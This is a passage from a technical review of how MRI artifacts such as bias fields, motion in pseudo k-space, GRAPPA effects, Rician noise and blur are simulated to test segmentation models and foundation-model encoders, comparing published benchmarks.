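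TorchIO's older code draws a new polynomial for each image of a patient, so the T1 and T2 scans get unrelated fields. The new code reuses one random seed, so images of the same size get the same field. This is closer to what happens when a patient is scanned twice in the same coil, at least for the receive part of the field.

### A paraboloid that goes below zero

Mielcarz and colleagues used a simpler field that is brightest at the centre of the volume and falls off towards the edges:

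$$B=1-\lambda\,(p^2+q^2+s^2)$$

Here $p$, $q$ and $s$ are the voxel's distances from the centre along the three axes, each as a fraction of the volume's full length along that axis. The strength $\lambda$ rises from 0.6 to 1.4 over the five severity levels. The advantage over a random polynomial is that only the strength changes between levels.

In a corner, all three distances are 1/2, so the gain is $1-0.75\lambda$. This is 0.55 at the mildest level and $1-0.75\times1.4=-0.05$ at the strongest. The gain is negative whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 4/3, which is impossible for a real coil. The program then clips everything below 0 to 0, so any tissue there turns black and no later correction can recover it.

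Clipping at the bottom of the range probably did no harm in this experiment, because brain-tumour scans in this format have the skull removed and the corners are empty. It could delete real tissue in a tightly cropped or abdominal scan. Taking an exponential, as TorchIO does, avoids the problem. Clipping at the top of the range can also lose detail: if the image already runs from 0 to 1, a gain of 1.65 turns everything above 0.61 white. The paraboloid never exceeds 1, so it doesn't cause this.

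The bias within the brain is also weaker than the nominal strength implies. At the strongest level, tissue 90 voxels from the centre of a 240-voxel axis has a gain of $1-1.4\times(90/240)^2=0.80$.

The simulated field's shape is more unusual than its strength. Its bright centre and dark edges resemble the transmit field in a head at 7 tesla, but Mielcarz's scans came from 1.5 tesla scanners, where receive coils around the head would more likely brighten the edges. As $\lambda$ rose, the five encoders' representations still moved further from those of the clean scans, while a separate segmentation model's output changed comparatively little.

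### Fields from real scans

To get a realistic shape, a tester can estimate the field in a real scan and apply it to a clean one. The usual tool is N4, the correction algorithm from Tustison and colleagues. It takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Writing $\hat u$ for $\log u$ and so on, and leaving out the noise, the model becomes

$$\hat v=\hat u+\hat f$$

N4 relies on the histogram of brightness. Without a field, each tissue forms a fairly narrow peak, and a field smears the peaks out. The algorithm sharpens the histogram, works out how bright each voxel should then be, and subtracts this from its current brightness. The difference contains the field along with noise and anatomy, so N4 fits a smooth surface to it, a B-spline controlled by a coarse grid of points. It subtracts that surface from the log image and repeats:

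$$\hat u_n=\hat u_{n-1}-S\big\{\hat u_{n-1}-E[\hat u\,|\,\hat u_{n-1}]\big\}$$

$E[\hat u\,|\,\hat u_{n-1}]$ is the expected true brightness given the current estimate, and $S$ is the smooth fit. Adding up the subtracted surfaces gives the log of the estimated field.

The spacing of the grid points determines how quickly the estimated field can vary. N4's predecessor, N3, used 200 mm by default. Tustison and colleagues cite one study in which 50 to 100 mm worked better at 3 tesla, and another in which 30 to 50 mm did. Smaller spacings help because stronger magnets produce fields that vary faster across the body. They tested N4 on 20 simulated brains, with known fields that ran from 0.9 to 1.1 or from 0.8 to 1.2. N4 recovered the fields better than N3 when the noise was high or the grid was fine, but N3 did better with the coarsest grid and the least noise.

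An estimated field has a plausible strength and shape, but it contains only what N4 can detect and mostly omits changes in contrast. It may also include some real anatomy, because a large, smooth lesion can look like shading. Its overall scale is arbitrary, since doubling the field and halving the image gives the same scan.

In *Measure Before You Repair*, Sefercioglu, Unal and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that diagnoses and repairs artifacts in brain scans. For their test data, they used N4 to remove the existing shading from scans of volunteers, then added simulated fields no stronger than those N4 had removed. This sensibly avoids absurd severity levels. But the agent also uses N4 to detect the field and divide it out, so the test includes few fields that N4 would struggle with and provides little evidence about shading that N4 misses in real scans.

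### Fields chosen to do harm

Random fields show how a model does on average. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation*, searched instead for the field that changes a model's output most. They put a 4 × 4 grid of control points over a heart slice, interpolated it with a cubic B-spline and took the exponential to get a field $\Phi$. The search is

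$$\max_{\mathbf c}\;D\big[m(I),\,m(I\times\Phi(\mathbf c))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\Phi-1|\le 0.3$$

where $m$ is the segmentation network, $\mathbf c$ holds the control points, and $D$ measures how far the two outputs differ, both in their probabilities and in their outlines. The program starts from random control points, computes the gradient of $D$ and moves the points in the direction that increases it. It then rescales the field so that the gain stays between 0.7 and 1.3. No expert outline is necessary, because the search compares the model only with itself.

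Chen and colleagues designed adversarial bias fields for training. They trained networks on healthy hearts and tested them on healthy hearts and four kinds of heart disease. The average Dice score was 0.841 with ordinary augmentation, 0.852 with random bias fields and 0.868 with adversarial ones. The harmful fields mostly affected slices where the network's predictions were already uncertain, such as those with an unclear boundary or a similar structure nearby. These results suggest that random sampling often misses the fields that most degrade a network's performance, so a model that passes a test with a few random fields may still be vulnerable to others.

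Chen's team searched for a harmful bias field with a single gradient step, which was enough for training but is unlikely to find the most harmful field. A tester who wants something near the worst case would need to search more thoroughly. The follow-up, *Enhancing MR Image Segmentation with Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2021), limits the field's strength with one number, which could serve as the severity level.

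The coarse grid is essential. *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition* (2020) shows that a search that can set each pixel's gain separately fools the model easily, but the resulting field looks like noise. Even a smooth adversarial field can't be used to estimate how often a model will fail in a hospital, because a real scanner's shading isn't optimized to exploit the model's weaknesses.

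### What preprocessing removes

Many pipelines run N4 bias-field correction before the model, and nearly all normalise brightness. Both steps can remove much of a simulated field, so the test result depends on whether the tester adds the field before or after them.

Normalisation to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 cancels any constant gain, because the gain scales the brightness, the mean and the standard deviation equally. RandomBiasField's constant term therefore has no effect on a model whose inputs are normalised this way. Normalisation does not remove variation in gain across the image. If white matter has a true brightness of 100 and grey matter 70, gains from 0.9 to 1.1 make the darkest white matter 90 and the brightest grey matter 77, so white matter is still brighter everywhere. With gains from 0.8 to 1.2, the darkest white matter is 80 and the brightest grey matter 84.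 Rescaling the whole image cannot correct this overlap, so a model has to use position or shape to tell the two tissues apart.

N4 can correct a simulated bias field because its correction varies across the image. It should remove a cubic polynomial field particularly well, since the field is smooth, purely multiplicative and has no added noise. The bumpier fields from TorchIO version 2 may partly remain, depending on the grid spacing. If the tester adds a field to the original scan and then runs the full pipeline, including N4, a small drop in Dice may therefore reflect good correction rather than a robust model. If the tester adds the field after N4, the test includes shading that the hospital's pipeline would have removed.

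Both tests are worth running. The first estimates what would happen in use, and the second shows how much depends on the correction. *VHU-Net* (2025), which introduces a neural network for correcting bias fields in body scans, reports that training a segmentation network with random bias fields on 30% of its samples improved segmentation. Correcting the scans first worked consistently better, but the correction method was the paper's own, so the size of the advantage needs independent confirmation.

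If the starting scan already has shading, the simulated field multiplies the existing one, and the two may partly cancel. For example, a simulated gain of 1.25 cancels an existing gain of 0.8 on the left side. Chen's and Sefercioglu's teams both ran N4 before adding their fields, which avoids this problem.

Published bias fields vary widely in strength. The ratio of the highest gain to the lowest is 1.5 in the stronger N4 tests and at most 1.9 in Chen's fields. It reaches 5.7 in *Structure and Smoothness Constrained Dual Networks for MR Bias Field Correction* (2025), where the gains run from 0.3 to 1.7. A paper should report this ratio as measured inside the tissue, after any cropping, since the settings alone don't determine it.

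No published study seems to have checked whether simulated and measured bias fields affect a model in the same way. The receive part of the field would be fairly easy to test, because many scanners can save the same scan with and without their built-in shading correction, and dividing one image by the other gives a measured field. A tester could run a model on the uncorrected scan and on the corrected scan with a simulated field of equal strength, then compare the errors for each patient.

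## What is lost when k-space is computed from a finished image

A bias field acts on the finished image, but motion and undersampling affect k-space during the scan. Most simulators recreate them in pseudo k-space, which is computed from the finished image, because archives rarely offer raw data. *Simulating rigid head motion artifacts on brain magnitude MRI data* gives two large population studies, the UK Biobank and the German National Cohort, as examples. File size is probably one reason, since a volume with 256 voxels per side takes up about 34 megabytes as an image but 8.6 gigabytes as raw data from 64 coils. A motion simulator also needs a complete k-space to start from, and Wang and colleagues point out that raw 3D data rarely cover all of it.

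### Phase and mirror symmetry

A magnitude image contains only real numbers, which makes its k-space symmetric:

$$S(-\mathbf k)=S(\mathbf k)^*$$

The star means the complex conjugate, which flips the sign of the imaginary part. In a real scan, uneven magnetic fields, flowing blood and the coils give each voxel a phase, which breaks the symmetry.

For example, suppose a row of eight pixels has one bright point, at pixel 1. If the point's value is 1, the k-space entries at $k=2$ and $k=-2$ are $-i$ and $i$, which are conjugates. If the value is $i$, which has the same magnitude but a phase of 90°, the entries are 1 and −1, which are not conjugates. The stored image is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from it which k-space the scanner measured.

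The symmetry makes undersampling look less harmful than it is, because every collected line also determines its mirror image. If a mask keeps 64 of 256 lines, 20 in the centre and 44 at random, those lines and their mirror images add up to about 100, so the acceleration factor is effectively 2.6 instead of 4. Zero-filling doesn't use the extra information, but a reconstruction method that assumes a real image does.

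### Line order and the scanner's processing

A stored image doesn't show when the scanner collected each line of k-space. For Wang's brain scans, the scanner collected the lines in 52 bursts of 1.35 seconds, with 204 lines per burst. It used a quasi-random order that changed from scan to scan, so even the scan protocol wouldn't show when each line was collected.

The scanner also processes the data before anyone sees the image. *Implicit data crimes* (Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, 2022) describes a common step called zero-padding, in which the software surrounds the measured k-space with zeros. This gives the image more pixels but no more detail. When the software combines the coil images into a magnitude image, it introduces small artificial values in the padded region. The pseudo k-space therefore looks complete, although the scanner measured none of its outer part.

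Zero-padding weakens simulated motion. If padding has doubled the length of a k-space axis, the measured lines occupy only its middle half. By default, TorchIO simulates two movements, one third and two thirds of the way along the axis, so only a third of the measured lines come from moved copies of the image, compared with two thirds without padding. Shimron and colleagues recommend inspecting the k-space of stored images and cropping any padding.

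Filtering does less damage. Scanners often weaken the outer part of k-space to reduce ringing, which multiplies each entry by a number. A shift of the head also multiplies each entry by a number, so the two can be applied in either order. The order does matter for distortion correction, which warps the finished image to compensate for imperfect gradients. In a real scan, the software warps the artifacts along with the anatomy, but a simulator adds unwarped artifacts to an already corrected image. The error is usually small near the centre of the magnet and larger towards the edges of the image.

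Archives may also remove the face or the whole skull to protect privacy or simplify analysis. Fat in the scalp is bright on many scans and produces strong ghosts, which a simulation can't reproduce if the scalp is missing.

### Implicit data crimes

Shimron and colleagues measured how much better this hidden processing makes reconstruction algorithms look than they are. They processed raw knee scans in controlled ways, then undersampled the results as if they were original data. They tested compressed sensing, dictionary learning (which builds the image from small learned patches) and an unrolled neural network, tuning each one separately for each version of the data.

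Zero-padding lowers the measured error because most masks sample the centre of k-space more densely than the edge, and padding confines the real data to the centre. With twofold padding, a mask that kept 17% of the enlarged k-space kept 24% or 38% of the real data, depending on how densely it sampled the centre, so the true acceleration factor was 4.1 or 2.6 instead of the nominal 6. In a separate test at a nominal factor of 4, twofold padding lowered the measured error by 26% to 42% across the three algorithms.

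Lossy JPEG compression had a similar effect. It discards fine detail, so the algorithms have less to recover, and the reference image lacks the same detail. With strong compression, the error fell by 15% to 67%. In one example at the default setting, the network's error was 30% lower even though the reconstructions looked alike.

These gains disappear on real data. When the researchers trained a network on padded scans and applied it to unpadded ones, its performance dropped by up to 47% and details around the meniscus blurred. Their unprocessed baseline also used single-coil magnitude images, so the figures don't include any advantage from mirror symmetry.

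When all the algorithms in a comparison use processed data, they all benefit, so their ranking may still be valid. Shimron and colleagues accept that such comparisons are sometimes useful, but they note that researchers also compare acceleration factors across papers. A group working with raw data may then struggle to publish an honest result because another group has reported a higher factor on padded images.

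The same bias can make a stress test too easy. In Wohlrapp's test of tumour segmentation, for example, the radial masks sampled the centre of k-space more densely, so any padding in the stored images would have made the effective acceleration lower than the nominal 16×.

### GRAPPA when the head moves

A common method of parallel imaging is GRAPPA (generalized autocalibrating partially parallel acquisitions). As *Reconstruction techniques for accelerating dynamic cardiovascular magnetic resonance imaging* explains, it estimates each missing sample as a weighted sum of nearby measured samples from all the coils. If every second line is missing, a simple version for coil $j$ is

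$$\hat S_j(k)=\sum_{l=1}^{N_c}\big[w^-_{jl}\,S_l(k-1)+w^+_{jl}\,S_l(k+1)\big]$$

where $k$ is the line number, $N_c$ the number of coils and $w$ the weights. To find the weights, the scanner collects a solid block of calibration lines at the centre, where it can compare the estimates with measured values. It then uses the same weights throughout k-space.

Suppose the head shifts by 2 mm between the measurements of two neighbouring lines at about 0.25 cycles per millimetre. As in the earlier example, the shift flips the sign of the second line. If both lines would have been 1 without movement and both weights are 0.5, GRAPPA estimates the missing line as 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A composite of moved images would have either 1 or −1 there, because it takes each line from a single head position. Only a few estimates combine data from before and after a movement when the scanner collects lines in order,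 but many do when the order is interleaved or random.

Movement during calibration can do more harm. With 256 lines, twofold acceleration and 24 calibration lines, the scanner measures 140 lines and estimates 116. If the head moves while the scanner collects the calibration lines, the weights used to estimate all 116 missing lines may be wrong, even if the head stays still for the rest of the scan. These errors fall on every second line, so they can produce a faint copy of the head half a field of view away. A composite simulation would corrupt only the 24 calibration lines.

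Other reconstruction methods also depend on clean calibration data. *MotionDPS* (2026) reports that coil sensitivity maps had pronounced artifacts when they were estimated from motion-corrupted k-space with ESPIRiT, a standard method.

GRAPPA weights can also become outdated when the head moves. Marchetto and Gallichan (2024), in *Analysis of the effect of motion on highly accelerated 3D FatNavs*, studied this in quick, low-resolution images of fat used to track the head during a scan. They rotated these images by up to 20° on each axis or shifted them by up to 40 mm, multiplied them by fixed coil maps, and kept one sample in 16. They then ran GRAPPA with weights calculated at the original position. Large movements degraded the reconstruction and made the estimates of head position less accurate. Ordinary brain scans use much lower acceleration, so the effect should be milder there.

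### Fixed coils and a changing magnetic field

The coils stay in place while the head moves. Coil $j$, with sensitivity $c_j$, measures $\mathcal F(c_j\cdot M_s\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the image without coil shading, $M_s$ moves the head into position $s$, and $\mathcal F$ is the Fourier transform. Tissue that moves towards a coil therefore becomes brighter in that coil's signal. A stored image already contains some coil shading $c$, so a simulator that moves the image computes $\mathcal F(M_s(c\,\rho))$, and the shading moves with the head.

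Movement also changes the magnetic field, because the distortion caused by air in the sinuses and ear canals depends on the angle of the head. A simulator therefore can't simply rotate a measured field map with the head. *Prediction of motion induced magnetic fields for human brain MRI* (Zhou, Hagberg and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach with four volunteers at 3 tesla and found it unreliable for rotations above about 5°.

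As with breathing, the resulting phase error grows with echo time. If the signal's frequency changes by 10 Hz, the error is 11° after 3 milliseconds and 90° after 25 milliseconds.

In *Fast Reconstruction of Motion-Corrupted Data with Mobile-GRAPPA*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a correction method that can treat the coil and field effects separately. The journal version includes a test on a volunteer who moved in steps during a 3 tesla scan. The table gives the error remaining after each correction, relative to a slower reconstruction that models all the effects.

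| Effects corrected | Error at 10 ms echo time | Error at 25 ms echo time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 15% |
| Rotation and shift in k-space | 3% | 6% |
| Rotation, shift and coils | 3% | 5% |
| Rotation, shift and field | 2% | 2% |
| All of these | 2% | 2% |

Rotation and shift, which ordinary simulators include, account for most of the error here. Field effects matter mainly at the longer echo time, and coil effects matter little. At 7 tesla, a clean image required correcting for both. These results come from only one volunteer at each field strength, but they suggest that leaving out field and coil effects is a modest problem for short-echo head scans at 3 tesla.

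### Simulating the coils

With raw data, a simulator can include the coils. Singh, Dey and colleagues (2023), in *Data Consistent Deep Rigid MRI Motion Correction*, used 2D brain scans that a 48-channel head coil had collected in six bursts, or shots, per slice. Their simulation works like this:

1. Fill in the missing lines of a motion-free scan with a method similar to GRAPPA, and combine the coils into one magnitude image.
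2. Estimate each coil's sensitivity map with ESPIRiT, and extend the maps to the edge of the image so that they still cover the head after it moves.
3. Choose a shot at random for the movement. Draw a rotation of up to 10° and shifts of up to 10 mm within the slice.
4. Make images of the head before and after the movement, and multiply both by the same fixed coil maps.
5. Fourier-transform the results. Take the lines of the earlier shots from the first position and the rest from the second.
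6. Add noise to each coil's data, and reconstruct the image with the method from step 1.

In symbols, the data from coil $j$ are

$$y_j=\sum_s U_s\,\mathcal F\,C_j\,M_s\,x+\varepsilon$$

where $x$ is the image from step 1, $C_j$ multiplies it by the coil's map, $U_s$ selects the lines of shot $s$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The movement comes before the coil map, as it does in a scanner. The starting image has still lost its original phase, although the complex coil maps put some phase back. Singh and colleagues also leave out movement through the slice, movement within a shot and signal decay during a shot.

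They built one test case without simulating movement, by joining k-space lines from two real scans of the same person in different head positions. Lin's team did the same with five positions. The combined data include the correct coil and field effects for each position, and the tester knows exactly which scan each line came from. The method leaves out only what happens during the movement itself, so it seems underused wherever volunteers and raw data are available.

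Wu and colleagues added coils and GRAPPA to TorchIO's method without using raw data. They simulated eight coils, one at each corner of the volume, whose sensitivity falls off with distance as a Gaussian. They multiplied each moved copy of the image by the eight sensitivity maps, transformed the results to k-space, dropped every second line outside 24 calibration lines, and joined the segments along a chosen phase-encoding direction. They then filled in the missing lines with GRAPPA and combined the coils with a sum of squares.

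The coils alone darkened the centre of the image but didn't change the pattern of the motion artifact. GRAPPA made the artifact stronger. With the larger of two simulated movements, it also produced aliasing like that in a real scan of the same person moving. Wu and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye and gave no score, and the strength of the aliasing probably depends on the invented maps. Testers using this method should pass the clean scan through the same coils, so that they don't mistake the darker centre for an effect of motion.

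Starting from raw data doesn't guarantee realism either. Wang and colleagues matched eight real scans with severe motion to eight simulated ones that looked similarly corrupted, then ran the same correction method on all of them. A blinded reader compared all 64 real-simulated pairs and saw clearly more remaining artifact in the real scan in 75% of them, and similar amounts in the rest. However, the simulated scans came from the public dataset used to train the correction network, while the real ones came from another scanner. Some of the gap may therefore be due to this difference in data rather than to unrealistic simulated motion.

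### When pseudo k-space is good enough

Pseudo k-space is a reasonable choice for training augmentation. It is also adequate for truncation, provided the tester first crops any zero-padding.

Pseudo k-space should work fairly well for testing a segmentation model on head motion at 1.5 or 3 tesla, with short echo times and low acceleration, if the simulation matches the scan's line order and phase-encoding direction. The best evidence is that magnitude-based simulation agreed reasonably well with real motion in brain scans that used twofold GRAPPA, once researchers had matched the timing and direction. At high acceleration, long echo times or 7 tesla, a good result on pseudo k-space is much weaker evidence of how the model will perform on real scans.

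Pseudo k-space is unsuitable for measuring how far a scan can be accelerated, or for showing that a correction method's output is consistent with the scanner's data. Dabrowski and colleagues make this objection to Safari's physics-informed correction model, which was trained on artifacts added to finished images. The model checks its output against k-space, but the check means little if no scanner measured that k-space. Dabrowski's simulator starts from raw multi-coil data and generated a million training examples from only 53 motion-free acquisitions, 31 of them of test objects instead of patients.

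## How k-space artifacts compare with pixel-space noise and blur

Adding noise or blur to an image takes one line of code and doesn't require a k-space line order, coil maps or a reconstruction method. If models failed on blurred scans in the same way as on ghosted ones, testers could skip most of the k-space simulation. Noise and blur each have a simple equivalent in k-space, which makes them easier to compare with motion and ghosting.

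### Blur and noise in k-space

Gaussian blur replaces each voxel with a weighted average of its neighbours. In k-space, this multiplies every entry by

$$G(k)=e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2k^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the width of the blur in voxels and $k$ is the spatial frequency in cycles per voxel. With a width of one voxel, a wave 20 voxels long keeps 95% of its amplitude, a wave 4 voxels long ($k=0.25$) keeps 29%, and the shortest possible wave, 2 voxels long, keeps less than 1%. The factor is always positive, so no wave changes phase. Everything stays in place and the edges soften. Unlike truncation, this gradual decay causes no ringing.

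Motion instead changes the phases, which can move signal far from its true position. A blur one pixel wide spreads a bright point over about three pixels on each side. In the earlier example, a one-pixel move between interleaved passes put half of the point's energy half an image away.

If each of $V$ voxels gets independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, every k-space entry gets an error of the same typical size, $\sigma\sqrt V$. In a 256 × 256 slice with an average brightness of 0.3, noise of 0.1 gives each entry an error of about 26. The central entry is about 19,700, so it hardly changes. Near the edge of k-space, which encodes fine detail, the error can exceed the anatomy's own values, so noise hides fine detail first.

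A model can remove much of this noise by averaging neighbouring voxels, since the average of 100 voxels has a tenth of the noise of a single voxel. Averaging doesn't remove a ghost of the skull, because the ghost has the same sign over a large area. The ghost also has the skull's shape, so a model may mistake it for anatomy.

*Simulating rigid head motion artifacts on brain magnitude MRI data* lists ghosting, blurring and ringing as typical signs of motion. Gaussian blur imitates only the blurring.

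### Rician noise

Noise is often a pixel-space corruption only in the sense that the program adds it to voxels. A scanner's electronic noise is Gaussian in both the real and the imaginary part of k-space. The inverse Fourier transform of such noise is again Gaussian and independent from voxel to voxel, so adding it to the complex image has the same effect as adding it to fully sampled k-space. Taking the magnitude then gives

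$$M=\sqrt{(A+n_1)^2+n_2^2}$$

where $A$ is the true brightness and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are independent Gaussian values with standard deviation $\sigma$. $M$ follows a Rician distribution.

In bright tissue, Rician noise is nearly Gaussian. Where the true brightness $A$ is three times $\sigma$, the average measured brightness is about 6% too high, and at ten times $\sigma$ it is about 0.5% too high. In air, where $A=0$, the average is $1.25\sigma$ instead of zero, so the black background turns grey. Gaussian noise would leave that average at zero and make half the background voxels negative, which never happens in a magnitude image.

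Even the correct noise formula can produce an unrealistic scan if the tester applies it after skull-stripping. In hospital data, software removes the skull after the scanner has recorded the noise, so a skull-stripped scan has a perfectly black background however noisy the brain is. Mielcarz and colleagues added Rician noise to skull-stripped brain-tumour scans. At their settings of 0.07 to 0.15, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the noise raises the average background brightness from 0 to between 0.09 and 0.19. Shet and colleagues avoided this by adding noise only inside the brain.

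The signal-to-noise ratio is a more physically meaningful scale for noise than the brightness range. *Simultaneous Image Quality Improvement and Artefacts Correction in Accelerated MRI* adds complex Gaussian noise to k-space, halving the ratio at the strongest level. Because independent variances add, the new noise must have a standard deviation about 1.7 times that of the noise already in the scan.

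### Five encoders and a segmentation model

Mielcarz's team made the most direct comparison, testing four pixel-space corruptions (Rician noise, Gaussian blur, a bias field and a gamma change) and three k-space artifacts (spikes, ghosting and truncation). A gamma change raises every brightness value to a power, which changes the contrast. The team used the BraTS-Africa dataset, which contains scans of 95 people with brain tumours from six centres in Nigeria. They applied each of the seven corruptions at five levels to four MRI sequences per person, making 13,300 corrupted volumes.

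They ran these through five pretrained encoders, networks that turn a scan into a list of numbers (an embedding) for other models to use. To measure how much an artifact changes the embeddings, they used centered kernel alignment, or CKA. For the clean scans, CKA starts with a table of how similar each patient's embedding is to every other patient's, after subtracting the average embedding. It then compares this table with the one for the corrupted scans:

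$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

$K_{ij}$ is the similarity between patients $i$ and $j$ on clean scans, and $L_{ij}$ is their similarity on corrupted ones. A value of 1 means the artifact preserved the pattern of similarities, and values near 0 mean the pattern is lost.

| Encoder | Pretraining data | Fairly stable under | Most affected by |
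|---|---|---|---|
| 3DINO | about 100,000 MRI, CT and PET volumes of many organs | noise, blur, gamma, ghosting, truncation | spikes, strong bias fields |
| NeuroVFM | 5.24 million clinical MRI and CT volumes | blur, gamma, ghosting, truncation | spikes |
| Neuro-SimCLR | 44,958 brain MRI scans | ghosting, truncation | noise, bias fields, spikes |
| BrainFM | about 7,800 brain MRI and CT images | mild settings | noise, blur, bias fields, ghosting, truncation |
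| BrainIAC | 32,015 brain MRI scans | little | most corruptions, especially in k-space |

Neuro-SimCLR is more robust to ghosting than to noise, while BrainIAC's CKA falls almost to zero for the k-space artifacts. The encoders do not divide neatly into those robust to k-space artifacts and those robust to pixel-space ones.

Preprocessing may explain some of these differences. BrainIAC's pipeline normalises brightness using only nonzero voxels, which in a skull-stripped scan are the brain. Editing k-space puts small values throughout the empty background, so the pipeline then treats the background as tissue. 3DINO shrinks each scan to 112 voxels per side before encoding it. Mielcarz's strongest truncation keeps 107 samples along one axis, so it mostly removes detail that the shrinking would remove anyway.

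An artifact can change an encoder's embeddings even when CKA is high. If ghosting shifts every patient's embedding in the same direction, CKA stays at 1, but a classifier trained on clean embeddings might fail. NeuroVFM's CKA stayed high for several artifacts, yet its embeddings grouped by artifact in a two-dimensional plot. CKA also tends to be higher when embeddings vary in many independent directions and there are few scans. 3DINO's embeddings vary in the most directions, which could explain some of its lead.

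The team also used a measure called RankMe to estimate the effective number of those directions. This number stayed nearly constant in many cases where CKA fell sharply. In those cases, the artifacts had mostly rearranged the patients' embeddings relative to one another without making them more alike.

The artifacts ranked differently for segmentation. The team ran TumorSynth, a separate model that outlines the tumour and 17 healthy structures, and measured its segmentation consistency. Ghosting had the largest effect. The clean scan scores 1 by definition, and consistency fell to 0.79 at the mildest level of ghosting and 0.69 at the strongest, so about two thirds of the drop occurred at the mildest level. Rician noise had the second-largest effect and spikes the third, while blur, truncation, bias fields and gamma changes had smaller effects.

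Ghosting also led TumorSynth to mark structures outside the head, whereas the other corruptions mostly moved boundaries or changed regions slightly. But ghosting had little effect on three of the five encoders. A segmentation model labels each voxel, so it can't average out a false edge as easily as an encoder that summarises the whole scan.

### ROOD-MRI

*ROOD-MRI* (Boone, Biparva and colleagues, 2022), an earlier benchmark, gave a different ranking. It applied 11 transforms at five severity levels to whole-head scans. It tested segmentation of the hippocampus on 52 test scans, the ventricles (fluid-filled spaces in the brain) on 132, and white matter lesions on 159. The lesions appear as bright spots on FLAIR, a type of scan that darkens fluid.

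For each transform, they average the drop in Dice over the levels and give the milder ones more weight:

$$\text{degradation}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}w_s\,(\text{Dice}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Dice}_s)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}w_s},\qquad w_s=\left(\tfrac23\right)^s$$

Here $s$ is the severity level. The weights reflect the team's view that extreme scans are rarer in practice. Level 1 makes up 38% of the total and level 5 only 8%, so the result depends heavily on how strong the "mild" setting is. A second score includes the clean scans, for people who want to choose the best model overall. The team also calculates how much performance varies between patients, and recalculates all the scores using a measure of boundary distance.

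The table gives the weighted drop in Dice for a U-Net trained with no augmentation except random flips and patch sampling.

| Transform | Hippocampus | Ventricles | White matter lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rician noise | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Gamma above 1 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Ghosting | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Random motion | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Gamma below 1 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
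| Lower resolution, all axes | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Lower resolution, one axis | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Bias field | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Rotation and shift | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Elastic deformation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Noise reduced performance the most in every task. Ghosting was about three times as harmful for lesions as for the other two targets, probably because lesions have no fixed shape or position that would help the network reject false ones. Skull ghosts that overlapped the brain looked like lesions beside the ventricles, and the network labeled them as lesions. This happened most often when the transform's number of ghosts was set to two, which also makes each ghost as strong as possible.

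Noise mostly made the network miss voxels. Boone and colleagues point out that missed voxels may give an unusually small volume, which can alert the user, while false lesions can leave the total looking normal. Blur sometimes caused false detections too, when the network mistook the blurred skull for lesions and the sinuses for ventricles.

The team also compared the U-Net with UNETR, which replaces the U-Net's convolutional encoder with a transformer that relates distant parts of the image to one another. UNETR was more robust overall, mainly to noise, blur and lower resolution. At the strongest blur, the U-Net's Dice score for ventricles fell to 0.04, while UNETR's stayed above 0.50.

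Boone and colleagues suggest that averaging explains part of this. The U-Net's first layer combines 27 voxels at a time, while UNETR's combines 4096. Averaging with equal weights would reduce independent noise about 5-fold over 27 voxels and 64-fold over 4096, though trained layers don't weight voxels equally. Averaging would help much less against a ghost that covers the whole block.

### Brain-tumour and prostate tests

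In *Simulated MRI Artifacts*, Wang, Noll and colleagues (2022) tested a brain-tumour U-Net against seven failures. Four arise in the scanner (motion, signal loss near metal, aliasing and uneven brightness) and three in processing (mislabelled sequences, misaligned sequences and leftover skull). They did not test noise or blur, but they applied the same range of head movement in two ways. In the motion test, they moved the head to ten positions and replaced parts of k-space with data from those positions. In the misalignment test, they moved the whole image of one sequence and left the other three in place.

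On FLAIR, misalignment lowered Dice more than motion did. For 34 aggressive tumours, mean Dice fell from 0.907 to 0.720 with the strongest motion and to 0.666 with misalignment. For 44 low-grade tumours, it fell from 0.868 to 0.603 and 0.523, respectively. On the other three sequences, results from the two tests differed by no more than 0.02. Motion leaves part of k-space in its original position, which probably helps the network find the tumour. The expert outline also stays fixed, so some of the drop with misalignment may occur because the network correctly follows the moved FLAIR image.

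Wang's aliasing test resembles ghosting, with up to eight extra copies of the head, but it had little effect. When only FLAIR was corrupted, Dice fell from 0.907 to 0.890 for aggressive tumours and from 0.868 to 0.815 for low-grade ones, as the network could still use the other three sequences. Uneven brightness affected all four sequences at once and lowered Dice to 0.768 and 0.663 respectively. The number of corrupted sequences can therefore matter as much as the type of artifact. The simplest error, replacing FLAIR with another sequence, had the largest effect, cutting Dice for low-grade tumours to as little as 0.15.

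Shet's team corrupted all four sequences but found much smaller effects. Their strongest bias field lowered average Dice from 0.900 to 0.882, blur lowered it by a similar amount, and noise and gamma changes had little effect. They used nnU-Net, a segmentation package that configures itself for each dataset. Its standard training adds noise, blur and gamma changes but no bias fields, so the network had already been trained on three of the four corruptions.

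*Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* reports the reverse for noise. It tests two networks on simulated brains with tumours, using only pixel-space corruptions. At the third of five levels, noise lowered the better network's Dice from 0.990 to 0.486, while "motion" lowered it only to 0.962 and Gaussian blur to 0.958. The motion and blur scores are unsurprisingly close, because the test simulates motion as a blur along a line, as in a photograph of a moving object. This blur produces no ghosts, so the motion score is weak evidence of how the network would handle MRI motion.

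The noise result may also overstate how badly the network outlines tumours. The same network scored 0.911 on slices that contained a tumour when the paper averaged 30 runs with randomly disabled units. The paper attributes the higher score to the averaging, but the 0.486 score also includes slices without tumours, which make up about half the dataset. The other results are consistent with a scoring rule that gives a tumour-free slice 1 if the network marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything. Under that rule, a few false pixels in tumour-free slices could cause most of the drop.

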